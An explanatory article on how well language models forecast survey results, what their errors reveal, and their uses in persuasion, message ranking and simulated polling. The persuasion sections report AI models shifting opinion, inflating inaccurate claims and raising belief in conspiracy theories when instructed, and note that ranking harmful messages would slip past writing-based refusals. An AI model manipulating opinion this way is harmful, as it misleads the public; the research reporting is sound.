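Neither Metaculus nor ForecastBench publishes a separate score for questions about polls, so their results don't show whether models now forecast polls as well as the best people do. The closest category at Metaculus is questions with a numerical answer, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. In spring 2026, the bots beat the Pros on these questions, with a score of 3.5, and lost on yes/no and multiple-choice questions. But there were only 21 continuous numerical questions, and Metaculus advises against putting much weight on the difference.

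Tournament questions about polls would probably also favour anyone who can look up the last result. Suppose a tournament asks whether a president's approval rating will be above 40% next month, and the latest poll has it at 41%. If results typically move by 3 points between polls, the chance is about 63%. A person or a bot can work that out without understanding why anyone approves of the president. When no pollster has asked a question before, neither has an earlier result to use, and the accuracy of their forecasts depends on what they know about the public.

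Another gap between models and human forecasters involves conditional questions, such as how a party's support would change if it backed a tax rise. Alexander reports that about a year before his article, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The experts he consulted thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on them.

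The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, along with questions that ask for a range of possible values instead of a single probability, which would suit survey percentages. If the institute included unpublished polls on unfamiliar subjects and scored them separately, it could directly compare models with human forecasters on survey prediction, which has not yet been done.

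## What forecast errors show about a model's knowledge of society

A model can forecast a poll accurately even if it has learned little about the people who answered it. It may have been trained on the result of a similar poll, or it may have learned only which party favours the policy. Its errors help to show which kind of knowledge it used, because each kind should lead to wrong forecasts on different questions.

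### A social world-model and its rivals

The most ambitious explanation for accurate forecasts is a social world-model, which would be an internal representation of who believes what, and why, that can be used to answer questions nobody has asked before. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) describes something close to this, an implicit mapping from context, including demographic signals, to plausible beliefs and choices. Such a mapping covers who believes what, but not why. A model that also represents why rural drivers oppose a fuel tax should predict less opposition when the government refunds them the money.

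There are two simpler explanations. One is recall, meaning that the model remembers published percentages and reuses them for the same question or a very similar one. The other is a party rule. The model works out which side each party would take, and reads everyone's opinion off their party. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Question pollsters often ask | New question that divides the parties | New question that doesn't |
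|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Very accurate | Little better than a guess | Little better than a guess |
| Party rule | Accurate if the parties disagree | Accurate | Little better than a guess |
| Social world-model | Accurate | Accurate | Clearly better than a guess |

All three could be partly true of the same model. The last column matters most, because only a social world-model predicts good forecasts there.

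### Where the errors fall

Some of the accuracy clearly comes from recall, since Claude Fable 5.2 forecast the much-published General Social Survey far better than any of the other older surveys. Further results from Bang and colleagues suggest that Fable has also memorized some of that survey's subgroup results. Matching the accuracy of its unaided forecasts for twenty groups would require surveying 4.7 times as many group members as matching the accuracy of simply using the overall result for each group. For party groups in new polls, the ratio was 3.2. GPT-6 Astra's ratio was lower on the old survey (1.7) than on the new polls (2.2), so the old questions weren't simply easier for every model.

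But recall can't explain most of the accuracy on new polls. When Bang and colleagues left out regular tracking questions, such as presidential approval, Fable's forecasts were worth 48 respondents, only one fewer than before. In the weekly polls, its forecasts were less accurate for questions asked only once than for recurring ones, but still far more accurate than assuming an equal share for each answer.

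The model might also be recalling more loosely, by blending the results of many similar questions in its training data, and this is harder to rule out. Bang and colleagues trained a machine-learning method on question wording and real results. It worked in roughly this way, and it did badly until it could also use Fable's forecasts. However, it learned from about 200 questions, while a language model's training data may include the results of many thousands.

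The party rule fits the errors of simulated respondents well. THESEUS was nearly right about votes for Congress but far off on awareness of the strike on Venezuela, which party does little to predict. When opinion follows from a few known traits, a language model may predict it no better than a simpler model that uses only those traits. *Learning from Convenience Samples* (2025) fine-tuned a language model (trained it further) on survey answers, then used it to predict people's votes. In one of its tests, an ordinary classifier given only a table of respondents' traits did about as well as the language model, whether or not the table included party identification.

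Direct estimates are harder to explain this way. When Fable was given the overall result, its estimates for every kind of group, including men and women, were more accurate than using the overall result for each group. The party rule could still explain some of this advantage. Suppose 80% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans support a policy, and 55% of women and 45% of men are Democrats, with everyone else Republican. The rule then predicts 53% support among women and 47% among men. Nobody seems to have compared models with a forecast that uses only each group's party mix, so we don't know how much the models know beyond that.

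Even the party rule requires some knowledge of society, because a forecaster has to work out which side each party will take. Bang and colleagues also tried a standard statistical model that pools results across groups without a language model. Its forecasts were as useful as surveying 16 group members, barely more than the 15 for copying the overall result, perhaps because it couldn't predict which groups would favour a given policy.

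Evidence on new questions whose answers don't follow party lines is limited and mixed. GPT-4.5 did well at estimating everyday norms, such as whether people should laugh at a job interview, which have little to do with party. But the models that Meister and colleagues tested did worse on book preferences than on politics. Bang and colleagues had twelve models predict which of four chatbot replies people would prefer. The forecasts were as informative as responses from 5 to 14 people, but there is no simple baseline to compare them with.

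Bang and colleagues could easily check this more directly. They have results by party for 113 of their new questions, so they could sort those questions by how much the parties disagree and see whether accuracy is lower when the parties disagree less.

### What a model states and how it answers in a role

How a model is asked also affects how much it seems to know. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, October 2026) compared the percentages a model states for a group with its token probabilities when it answers in that group's role. The paper calls the first the model's knowledge and the second its behaviour. On World Values Survey questions, the most likely answer differed between the two 37% of the time, averaged over three open models. For example, a model might state that most people in a country agree with something, then disagree when answering as a typical person from that country.

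The models' top answers were about equally accurate whether they stated percentages or answered in a role, so disagreements between the two methods don't show that the stated percentages reflect better knowledge. Liu and colleagues scored the top answers from 0 to 1 by how close they came to the group's real top answer. The models scored 0.77 to 0.81 with stated percentages and 0.75 to 0.81 in a role, and Llama 3.1 70B did slightly better in a role. Some of the disagreements may also be near-ties. If a model states 34%, 33% and 33%, a tiny shift could change its top answer.

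The main difference is in the spread of answers, which Liu and colleagues measured with normalised entropy, where an even split scores 1. Across three sets of questions and six models, real groups averaged 0.75. The stated percentages averaged 0.85, which is somewhat too even, and the answers in a role averaged 0.32, which is far too concentrated.

Forecasts that spread percentages too evenly can give a false impression of knowledge. When the prompt named no country, Mongolia was the second-closest match to OLMo 3.1 32B's stated percentages among 66 countries and regions, although the model's training data contained virtually no Mongolian text. Mongolians' real answers were spread almost evenly across the options, so any even forecast would have matched them. This is another reason to compare the model's score for each country with the score of a forecast that gives every option an equal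 share.

Liu and colleagues propose a weighted average of the two distributions. Averaging raised the share of questions where the top answer matched the model's answer when playing a role from 72% to 96%, but it also raised the total variation distance from real opinion from 0.288 to 0.338. The average may therefore be useful for studying how a model will behave, but the stated percentages are better for forecasting public opinion.

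### Why answers in a role are so uniform

Language models have long given answers that are too uniform. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) found that text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model trained with human feedback, reduced Democrats' varied opinions to a single typical answer. Comparisons of base models with their post-trained versions suggest that post-training causes this uniformity, but they don't show how.

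One possibility is that post-training gives the model a default character, the helpful assistant, which then plays each simulated respondent. Given only a short description of the respondent, the assistant may fall back on a stereotype. This idea doesn't seem to have been tested directly on surveys, but Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, studied how taking on a role changes a model's internal representations. They told eight post-trained models to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican, then measured how the representations of 9,493 common words changed.

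In Llama 3.1 8B without a role, whether a word leaned liberal or conservative had almost no relation to whether it leaned good or bad (a correlation of 0.02). In the liberal role, liberal-leaning words also leaned good (0.75), as did conservative-leaning words in the conservative role (0.79). Across the eight models, the differences between the two roles also resembled those between simple word models trained separately on liberal and conservative texts (an average correlation of 0.64). These results suggest that a role changes the assistant more than superficially.

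Even when playing a conservative, the model rarely took certain positions, such as denying climate change. If the same happens in surveys, simulated conservatives will almost never give some answers that real conservatives do.

The simpler explanation is that post-training narrows the range of a model's output whatever the task. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) tested one model at successive stages of training. At each stage, the model took on the roles of people described to it, from twelve countries, and answered questions from the World Values Survey. The last column divides the standard deviation of the simulated answers by that of the real ones, so a value of 1 means the two vary equally.

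| Stage | Individual answers predicted exactly | Spread compared with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model (Llama 3.1 70B) | 50.3% | 1.22 |
| After training on example replies | 51.2% | 0.59 |
| After training on preferred replies | 49.7% | 0.64 |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.60 |

The first stage of post-training cut the spread in half and barely improved accuracy, and the later stages didn't restore the spread. Making the output more random hardly helps either. When Ziaei tried this on two models trained further on the survey, the ratio for the larger one rose only from 0.50 to 0.51. These results fit both explanations, because the first stage of post-training is also where a model learns to reply as an assistant.

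Tasks without a role help separate the two explanations. Meister and colleagues found a similar mismatch in simulated coin flips, which involve no character. The three models in *Speak vs. Know* also gave different top answers on 38% of questions when the prompt named no group, almost the same share as when it named one. So the mismatch between stating and answering doesn't depend on playing another character. This favours the simpler explanation, though role-playing may add other errors, such as the missing climate sceptics.

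The problem may also be shrinking in the strongest models. Bang and colleagues averaged the responses of sixteen simulated people on older surveys and compared that average with the model's direct estimate. For Fable, the average was as accurate as a sample of 22 real respondents, and the direct estimate was as accurate as a sample of 23. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the figures were 16 and 20.

### What models learn from survey data

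If post-training hides what a model knows, further training on survey results might bring it out. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues built a dataset called SubPOP for *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025), with 3,362 questions and about 70,000 results for particular groups. They trained four models, mostly small ones, on Pew questions to make the models' token probabilities match each group's real percentages. They started from base models, which earlier work had found to do better at this task.

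The models were then tested on Pew surveys left out of training and on the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The table shows the normalised Wasserstein distance for the largest model, Llama 3 70B. The last column shows the distance that sampling error alone would produce.

| Test questions | Equal shares | Before training | After training | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
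| Other Pew surveys | 0.178 | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| General Social Survey | 0.208 | 0.160 | 0.096 | 0.033 |

Suh and colleagues report a reduction of 32–46% on the other Pew surveys, but their published averages for the four models imply 32–40%. They report a reduction of 39–42% on the General Social Survey.

The models also improved on groups that weren't in the training data. The data had no results by age, but Llama 2 7B improved about as much on age groups as on the groups it had trained on. The data also covered only two of six education levels. After training, the model's forecasts for people with similar education resembled each other, as real opinions do, whereas the untrained model's forecasts showed no such pattern. A model that had only memorised the training groups' results couldn't have done this.

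However, these results don't prove that the models have an internal model of society. The test surveys were already public, so the training may partly have taught the models to retrieve figures they had already read. The models may also have learned the usual shape of survey answers. A random quarter of the training data produced 72–78% of the improvement in three of the models, which suggests that much of what they learned was general. Suh and colleagues don't establish why the training carries over so well or when it would fail.

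*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) reports that training a small Llama model on Pew questions reduced its average Wasserstein distance on new ones from 0.22 to 0.13. Without any training, a single temperature setting that spread out all the model's answers reduced the distance to 0.17, more than half of that gain, so much of the benefit of training may come from correcting the general shape of the answers. Jo also found that training on one topic helped with another only if the two were related, as politics and trust in institutions are. A version of the model trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost some of its creative ability, so training for one kind of forecast can damage unrelated skills.

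Experiments are another test of generalisation. Ziaei reports that Kolluri and colleagues (2025) trained models on SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million responses from 210 social science experiments. On experiments left out of the training, their strongest model's predictions were 26% more aligned with people's answers than its base model's were. When the training included some of an experiment's conditions, alignment on the other conditions improved by 71%. The training therefore carried over to new experiments, but it helped much more when the models had already seen part of the same experiment.

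Ziaei's training shows that a model can get better at predicting individual answers while getting worse at reproducing how much answers vary within a society. Ziaei trained the 70-billion-parameter model on individual answers to 15 World Values Survey questions and tested it on six others. Training raised the share of answers it predicted exactly from 49.7% to 57.9%, but the spread of its predictions fell from 0.64 to 0.50 of the spread in people's real answers. For Nigeria, the ratio was only 0.11.

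Giving each country's most common answer to every question would have scored 63.2%, with no spread, though this score is inflated because it uses the test answers. A model that learns from single answers is rewarded for moving towards the most common one. Suh and colleagues trained on whole distributions instead, which is probably a better method for forecasters. But factors other than the training target also matter, because when Ziaei rewarded a smaller model for matching the distribution, its spread fell to 0.21.

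### Political information inside the model

Researchers can also look for social knowledge in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A common tool is the linear probe, a formula for predicting something, such as a politician's ideology, from a weighted sum of activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations along the direction the probe found and check whether the output changes.

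Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, had three small models begin writing statements as 552 American politicians. They trained probes on the models' activations to predict each politician's score on a liberal–conservative scale based on voting records. The models might have memorised those scores, so the researchers applied the same probes to statements from 400 news outlets. The predictions had rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.80 with ratings of the outlets' political slant. Adding the probe's direction to the activations also made the models' essays more liberal or more conservative, most reliably on immigration and abortion.

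Later work found similar directions in newer models. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to study Llama 3.1 8B. When asked outright, the model identified the author's party 64% of the time. A probe on its activations ranked a Republican tweet above a Democratic one about 94% of the time. These measures aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that the model holds more information about party than its answers reveal. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) used a task closer to a survey, and shifted the same model's answers to a political questionnaire under all eleven wordings of the prompt.

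These studies support the party rule at least as much as a social world-model, since a model would need an internal left-right scale to infer people's opinions from their party. However, when Tam removed the partisan direction, some completions became neutral but others still leaned left or right, so one direction probably doesn't hold all the political information. Hu, Yang and colleagues, in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, also argue that a single axis can mix up separate concepts, and use several dimensions instead.

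Kozlowski and colleagues provide the best evidence that a model represents links between ideas. They shifted Llama's activations along one scale, such as soft to hard, and measured the effect on its judgements along another, such as good to bad. When Llama took a liberal role, the effects matched the liberal pattern of associations better than the conservative one, and the reverse was true when it took a conservative role. So the model connects concepts differently depending on whose view it adopts, which it would need to do to represent why people disagree. But none of these interventions tested forecasts of survey percentages, and they concern politics, not differences by age, income or region.

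### Whether accurate prediction shows understanding

Bickley argues that a system can predict people's responses without understanding their behaviour. He cites Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett's warning about "illusions of understanding", in which plausible output leads people to overestimate what anyone has understood. For example, GPT-4 exaggerated the effects in experiments, so a researcher who trusted its explanations could have badly misjudged how much the messages mattered.

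One reply is that understanding comes in degrees, and we judge it in people partly by what they can predict. An experienced pollster who overestimates the effect of a message still understands something about voters. This reply works only if the model also predicts well in situations where memory and simple rules fail. Researchers can test this by checking whether its forecasts change correctly when the reasons behind people's opinions change.

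A pollster could test whether a model relies on more than recall and party patterns by writing a few hundred new questions on subjects that no poll has covered. The model would make its forecasts before the interviews, and the pollster would then sort the questions by how much the parties disagreed. The model would have to beat two simple forecasts, one that copies the result of the most similar published question and one based only on each group's party mix. If it beat both on questions where the parties agreed, neither recall nor party mix could easily explain its accuracy.

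To test whether a model knows the reasons for people's opinions, the pollster could split the sample at random and ask each half a different version of a question, changing only one fact. For example, one version of the fuel tax question could include a refund to rural drivers, without mentioning any party. A model that represents people's reasons should predict that the refund raises support in rural areas and changes it little in cities. A rule based only on party would predict no change anywhere, and recalling past survey results would not help. With 500 rural respondents for each version, the measured difference would have a standard error of about 3 points, so the test would need many pairs of questions.

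With an open model, researchers could also remove the partisan direction and repeat the forecasts. If the forecasts rely mainly on the party rule, accuracy should fall sharply on the questions that divide the parties. If the model also has broader social knowledge, its forecasts for the other questions should be better than a guess before and after the removal. Tam's removal was incomplete, so before repeating the forecasts, researchers would have to check that the model could no longer identify which party favours a policy.

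## Uses in persuasion and the manipulation of opinion

A model that predicts how people will react to a message can be useful to a persuader even if it can't explain why they hold their opinions. A campaign can use the model's forecasts to rank messages and drop the weak ones without testing them on people. It can also choose its audience by predicting which groups will respond. Each forecast costs very little, so the campaign can repeat the process over thousands of drafts. The case for worrying about this also depends on the winning message reaching people who pay attention to it.

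### Ranking messages before anyone sees them

Ashokkumar and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 predicts the effects of experiments about as well as pooled human forecasts, also tested whether it could be misused to identify the social media content most likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley points out that a model may refuse to write anti-vaccination messages but still help someone pick the most effective ones from an existing set. He suggests safeguards against ranking and targeting harmful messages as well as against writing them. These would be hard to design, because a health agency deciding which false claims to rebut first might make the same request as someone trying to spread them.

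Ashokkumar and colleagues also examined the benign version of the task, in which a researcher uses the forecasts to choose interventions to test on real people. In either version, GPT-4's tendency to exaggerate effects can change the ranking of messages if it exaggerates some effects more than others. Suppose an argument about costs raises support for a policy by 3 points and a personal story raises it by 2. A model that multiplies the first effect by 1.5 and the second by 3 will forecast 4.5 and 6 points, and wrongly rank the story first. The size of the effect also matters when a campaign has to decide whether even its best message is worth the money.

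How much a campaign gains from ranking depends on how much its messages differ. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* gives corrected figures from a large archive of experiments that American campaigns ran on their own ads. The standard deviation of the ads' true effects on vote choice was 1.4 points in the 2018 races, and 0.5 and 0.3 points in the 2020 races for lower offices and for president. In each case this was roughly half the average effect. If a campaign picks the message with the highest forecast, its expected gain over a random pick is

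gain = r × σ × m

Here r is the correlation between forecast and real effects, σ is the standard deviation of the real effects, and m is how many standard deviations the best candidate message typically lies above the average. If the effects are normally distributed, m is 1.54 with ten candidate messages and 2.51 with 100. The table uses a σ of 0.5 points and an average effect of 1 point. Its last column shows how many people would have to see each message in an ordinary experiment to rank the messages as well as the forecasts do.

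| Correlation r | Pairs ranked correctly | Gain, best of 10 | Gain, best of 100 | Equally good test (people per message) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% | 15% | 25% | 420 |
| 0.4 | 63% | 31% | 50% | 1,900 |
| 0.85 | 82% | 65% | 107% | 26,000 |

The bottom row uses the correlation that Hewitt and colleagues reported for GPT-4 across experiments on many subjects. Telling apart two ads for the same candidate is probably much harder, as GPT-4's lower correlations in megastudies suggest. Nobody seems to have measured the correlation for rival ads in a single race, so the upper rows are probably a better guide.

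Even a weak forecaster could be useful, because people are poor at predicting what persuades. In *How Well Do Political Practitioners Actually Persuade the Public?*, the firm Grow Progress cites work by Broockman, Kalla and colleagues in which political professionals barely beat chance at predicting which messages persuade, and laypeople did no better. General rules about persuasion don't help much either. In the campaigns' archive, a regression on the common theories of persuasion explained between 0% and 39% of the variation in effects on vote choice, depending on the election.

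The table also shows diminishing returns, since going from ten candidate messages to 100 raises the gain by only about 60%. Even that figure assumes the extra messages are as varied as the first ten, and messages from a single language model tend to be alike.

### What made AI persuasive in large experiments

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, is the most direct test of ranking. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults had text conversations, averaging nine minutes, with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

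To test ranking, the researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change someone's mind. At every turn of a new conversation, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's mind most. This added 2.3 points to the effect of two open Llama models. The effect of the smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching a much larger commercial model. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average. The researchers suspect that these models write more consistent replies, so the candidates differ less.

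Ranking may be able to produce larger gains than these, because the predictor chose only among replies written with the same strategy. But the predictor had also learned from tens of thousands of real attempts at persuasion, an advantage that a general opinion forecaster lacks.

Personalization added even less, 0.43 points on average (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64). The researchers tried giving the persuading model the participant's initial opinion and reasons, training it on personal data, and choosing replies with a predictor that used the participant's age, ideology, party and other traits. No version added more than 1 point. Telling the model to fill the conversation with facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive, raising the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6.

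A forecaster of opinion offers ranking and targeting, which together added about one point for commercial models, while the average effect in these experiments was 9.4 points. Most of the effect came from giving people a lot of information quickly. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, since telling a Llama model to invent evidence made it no more persuasive.

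Newer experiments support the same explanation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with people, including elite debaters who had prepared for hours and could win cash bonuses. The AI shifted opinion by nearly 13 points, the debaters by 8.3 and professional canvassers by 6.9. When the researchers limited the AI to human writing speed and message length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it was no longer more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. In a separate test, the AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, and canvassers by 7 pence.

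In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model. The models substantially raised belief in the theory when told to promote it and substantially lowered belief when told to debunk it. Instructing the promoting model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its effect, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote conspiracies. These safeguards act on what a model writes, so they would do little to stop someone from using a model to rank messages written by people.

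### Choosing audiences and prompting action

Choosing whom to address may matter more than tailoring the message. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model and methods would shift opinion by 15.9 points overall and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. A campaign that wants to change minds should therefore talk to opponents, many of whom it can identify from party registration or a short survey, without a sophisticated forecast.

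In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models urge 14,779 British adults to support one of eight causes and sign a real petition with their name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Changes in opinion came mostly from people who didn't already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did.

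The most effective messages for changing opinion and for producing signatures also differed. An information strategy was among the most effective at changing opinion but the least effective of eight at producing signatures, at 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies. Across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, effects on opinion and on signing had a correlation of 0.05. With so few combinations, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, but a campaign can't assume that the message that moves opinion most will also produce the most action. Someone who used an opinion forecast to choose a petition appeal could easily choose the least effective of the eight strategies.

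### Reaching people outside an experiment

The participants in these experiments were paid to take part, and many talked about politics for ten minutes or more. Few people would do that with a campaign's chatbot. According to the corrected appendix to the campaign archive, an ad's effect in a survey is about 100 times its effect in the field. At that ratio, choosing an ad that does half a point better in a survey gains 0.005 points in the field, or one vote in 20,000. This could still decide an extremely close election.

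The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months after their conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers note that digital content varies much more in exposure than in persuasiveness, so the number of people who see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is.

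### What forecasts add to ordinary message testing

Campaigns already test messages on people, so a forecast is useful to them only if it improves on those tests. Suppose a campaign has ten ads whose true effects differ as in the table, and shows each to 1,000 people. The correlation between the measured and true effects is then only about 0.3, because chance differences between groups of 1,000 are larger than the differences between the ads. The ad that tests best will be, on average, about 23% more effective than one picked at random. Adding a forecast that has a correlation of 0.2 with the true effects raises this to about 27%, if the errors of the forecast and the test are unrelated. Testing each ad on another 420 people would give the same improvement.

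For a group that can't afford any test, the same forecast raises the gain from zero to 15%. Forecasts would therefore help poor campaigns more than rich ones, just as they help small polls more than large ones. They might also appeal to someone who wants to spread harmful messages without being noticed, since forecasting doesn't require running test ads that others could see. This is conjecture, and such a person could also learn a lot by posting messages and counting shares.

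A careful campaign can combine data from human participants with model predictions. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) shows when adding predictions to a real experiment makes its results more precise, and provides software for dividing a budget between participants and predictions. Because people still supply the measurement, a bad model mostly wastes money and does little to mislead the campaign.

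Better forecasts of where the public stands would probably help a campaign less than better forecasts of a message's effect, because the campaign can usually look up or commission a poll. The main exceptions are new issues and groups too small to poll, but forecasts are least reliable for some of these.

### Risks to public knowledge of opinion

A forecast could also do harm without persuading anyone, by giving a false picture of public opinion. The evidence for such harm varies.

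Simulated results have already been presented as polls. One case is the Axios article that needed correcting. In another, the Public Sentiment Institute combined 373 real respondents with 114 AI agents in spring 2026, so AI agents made up nearly a quarter of its sample. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) reports that governments have also started using such simulations, for example to anticipate how rural voters would react to climate laws. The article describes a Collective Intelligence Project effort that gives a model a real group's demographics and earlier answers, uses the model to predict the distribution of answers to a new question, and compares the prediction with the group's actual answers. But institutions have no shared standard for how close the match must be before officials can rely on it.

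Published polls might lead people to join the side that seems to be winning (a bandwagon effect), rally to the one that seems to be losing, or stay at home if the result looks certain. These effects partly offset each other, so it is hard to predict even which side a poll would help overall. Any claim that a simulated poll has changed an election is conjecture. But simulated polls could mislead voters, because they can project the wrong winner, as Verasight's did in several Senate races in 2026.

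**AI-written answers in real surveys.** Courtney Kennedy says in Pew Research Center's *Q&A* that people are already using AI to fake survey responses at scale. The problem mainly affects opt-in surveys, which anyone can join for small payments. Pew recruits its panel members by randomly selecting home addresses, so nobody can enrol large numbers of fake people. A panel member could still have a chatbot answer for them, but only on one account and for a few surveys a month. It is uncertain how many opt-in answers come from AI.

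Fake answers distort estimates of rare opinions the most. Kennedy notes that respondents who don't answer in good faith tend to say yes. If 5% of a sample say yes to everything and 1% of real people believe a conspiracy theory, the poll will show about 6% believing it. On an evenly split question, the same fake answers shift the result by only 2.5 points.

AI-written answers could also make language models look like better forecasters than they are. If a tenth of a poll's answers came from bots that responded exactly as a model's forecast predicted, the gap between the forecast and the published result would shrink by a tenth. That would raise the number of respondents the forecast appears to be worth by almost a quarter. Nobody seems to have shown that this has happened.

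**Advance knowledge in betting markets.** People can bet on results such as a president's approval rating, and a trader with a good forecast could profit from those who lack one. This too is conjecture, and the advantage would be small. On recurring questions, even the best model was only slightly more accurate than repeating the last result. For a bet that approval will exceed 40% when the forecast is 41%, that improvement raises the chance of winning only from about 63% to 66%. Someone at the polling firm who has seen the unpublished result has a far greater advantage.

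### Claimed benefits and ethical objections

Low cost worries critics, but it is the main attraction for campaigns and public bodies. In *Using AI for Political Polling* (2024), Schneier, Berger and colleagues argue that AI can estimate opinion in populations too small to survey and answer follow-up questions immediately. They expected campaigns to use it privately first, and news organisations to keep using conventional polls until AI was right about a major election that the polls got wrong. They also proposed that a simulation should trigger a survey of real respondents whenever its estimate is uncertain. This fits the evidence that forecasts add most when only a few people have been interviewed, although models don't reliably detect their own errors.

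Pretesting public messages is probably the easiest use to defend. A health agency could have a model rank twenty versions of a vaccination leaflet, then test the best few on people. If the model ranks them badly, the agency discards a good version or two, but it has still measured the effect of the leaflet it sends out.

The main ethical objection would apply even to an accurate simulation. Kennedy argues that polls let people tell leaders about hardships and what they want done. eWEEK's article argues that a policy's legitimacy comes partly from listening to the people it affects, and warns that officials short of money may gradually let simulations replace public consultation. Schneier and colleagues reply that pollsters already rely heavily on statistical models to fill gaps in their data, so anyone uneasy about AI polling should be about as uneasy about polling today.

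That reply understates the difference. A pollster who weights a sample adjusts answers that people gave, so a surprising answer can still show up in the result. A simulation can miss the surprise, as it did in Schneier and colleagues' own experiment. The liberals they simulated with GPT-3.5 mostly opposed American intervention in Ukraine, and the simulated conservatives supported it. The model's training data ended in September 2021. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, real opinion was the other way round, so an official who consulted only the simulation would have misread both groups.

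### Disclosure rules

Existing rules only partly cover simulated polls. The American Association for Public Opinion Research, the main professional body for American pollsters, requires its members under its code of ethics to disclose who paid for a survey, how they found respondents, what they asked and how they weighted the answers. Honest disclosure for a simulated poll would have to reveal that there were no respondents. However, the code binds only members, and many companies that sell simulations come from the technology industry.

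The European Union's AI Act requires publishers to disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A journalist's own article about simulated percentages would therefore probably be exempt. The act also classes AI systems meant to influence votes as high-risk, but excludes those whose output voters never see directly, such as tools for organising a campaign. A model that ranks messages for campaign staff might well be excluded.

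AI companies set their own rules. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025, for example, prohibited political campaigning and lobbying. A company can enforce such a rule when someone openly asks for a campaign speech, but a request to estimate how a group will answer a survey question looks the same whether it comes from a campaign or a sociologist. These rules don't constrain the use of open models, which anyone can run privately.
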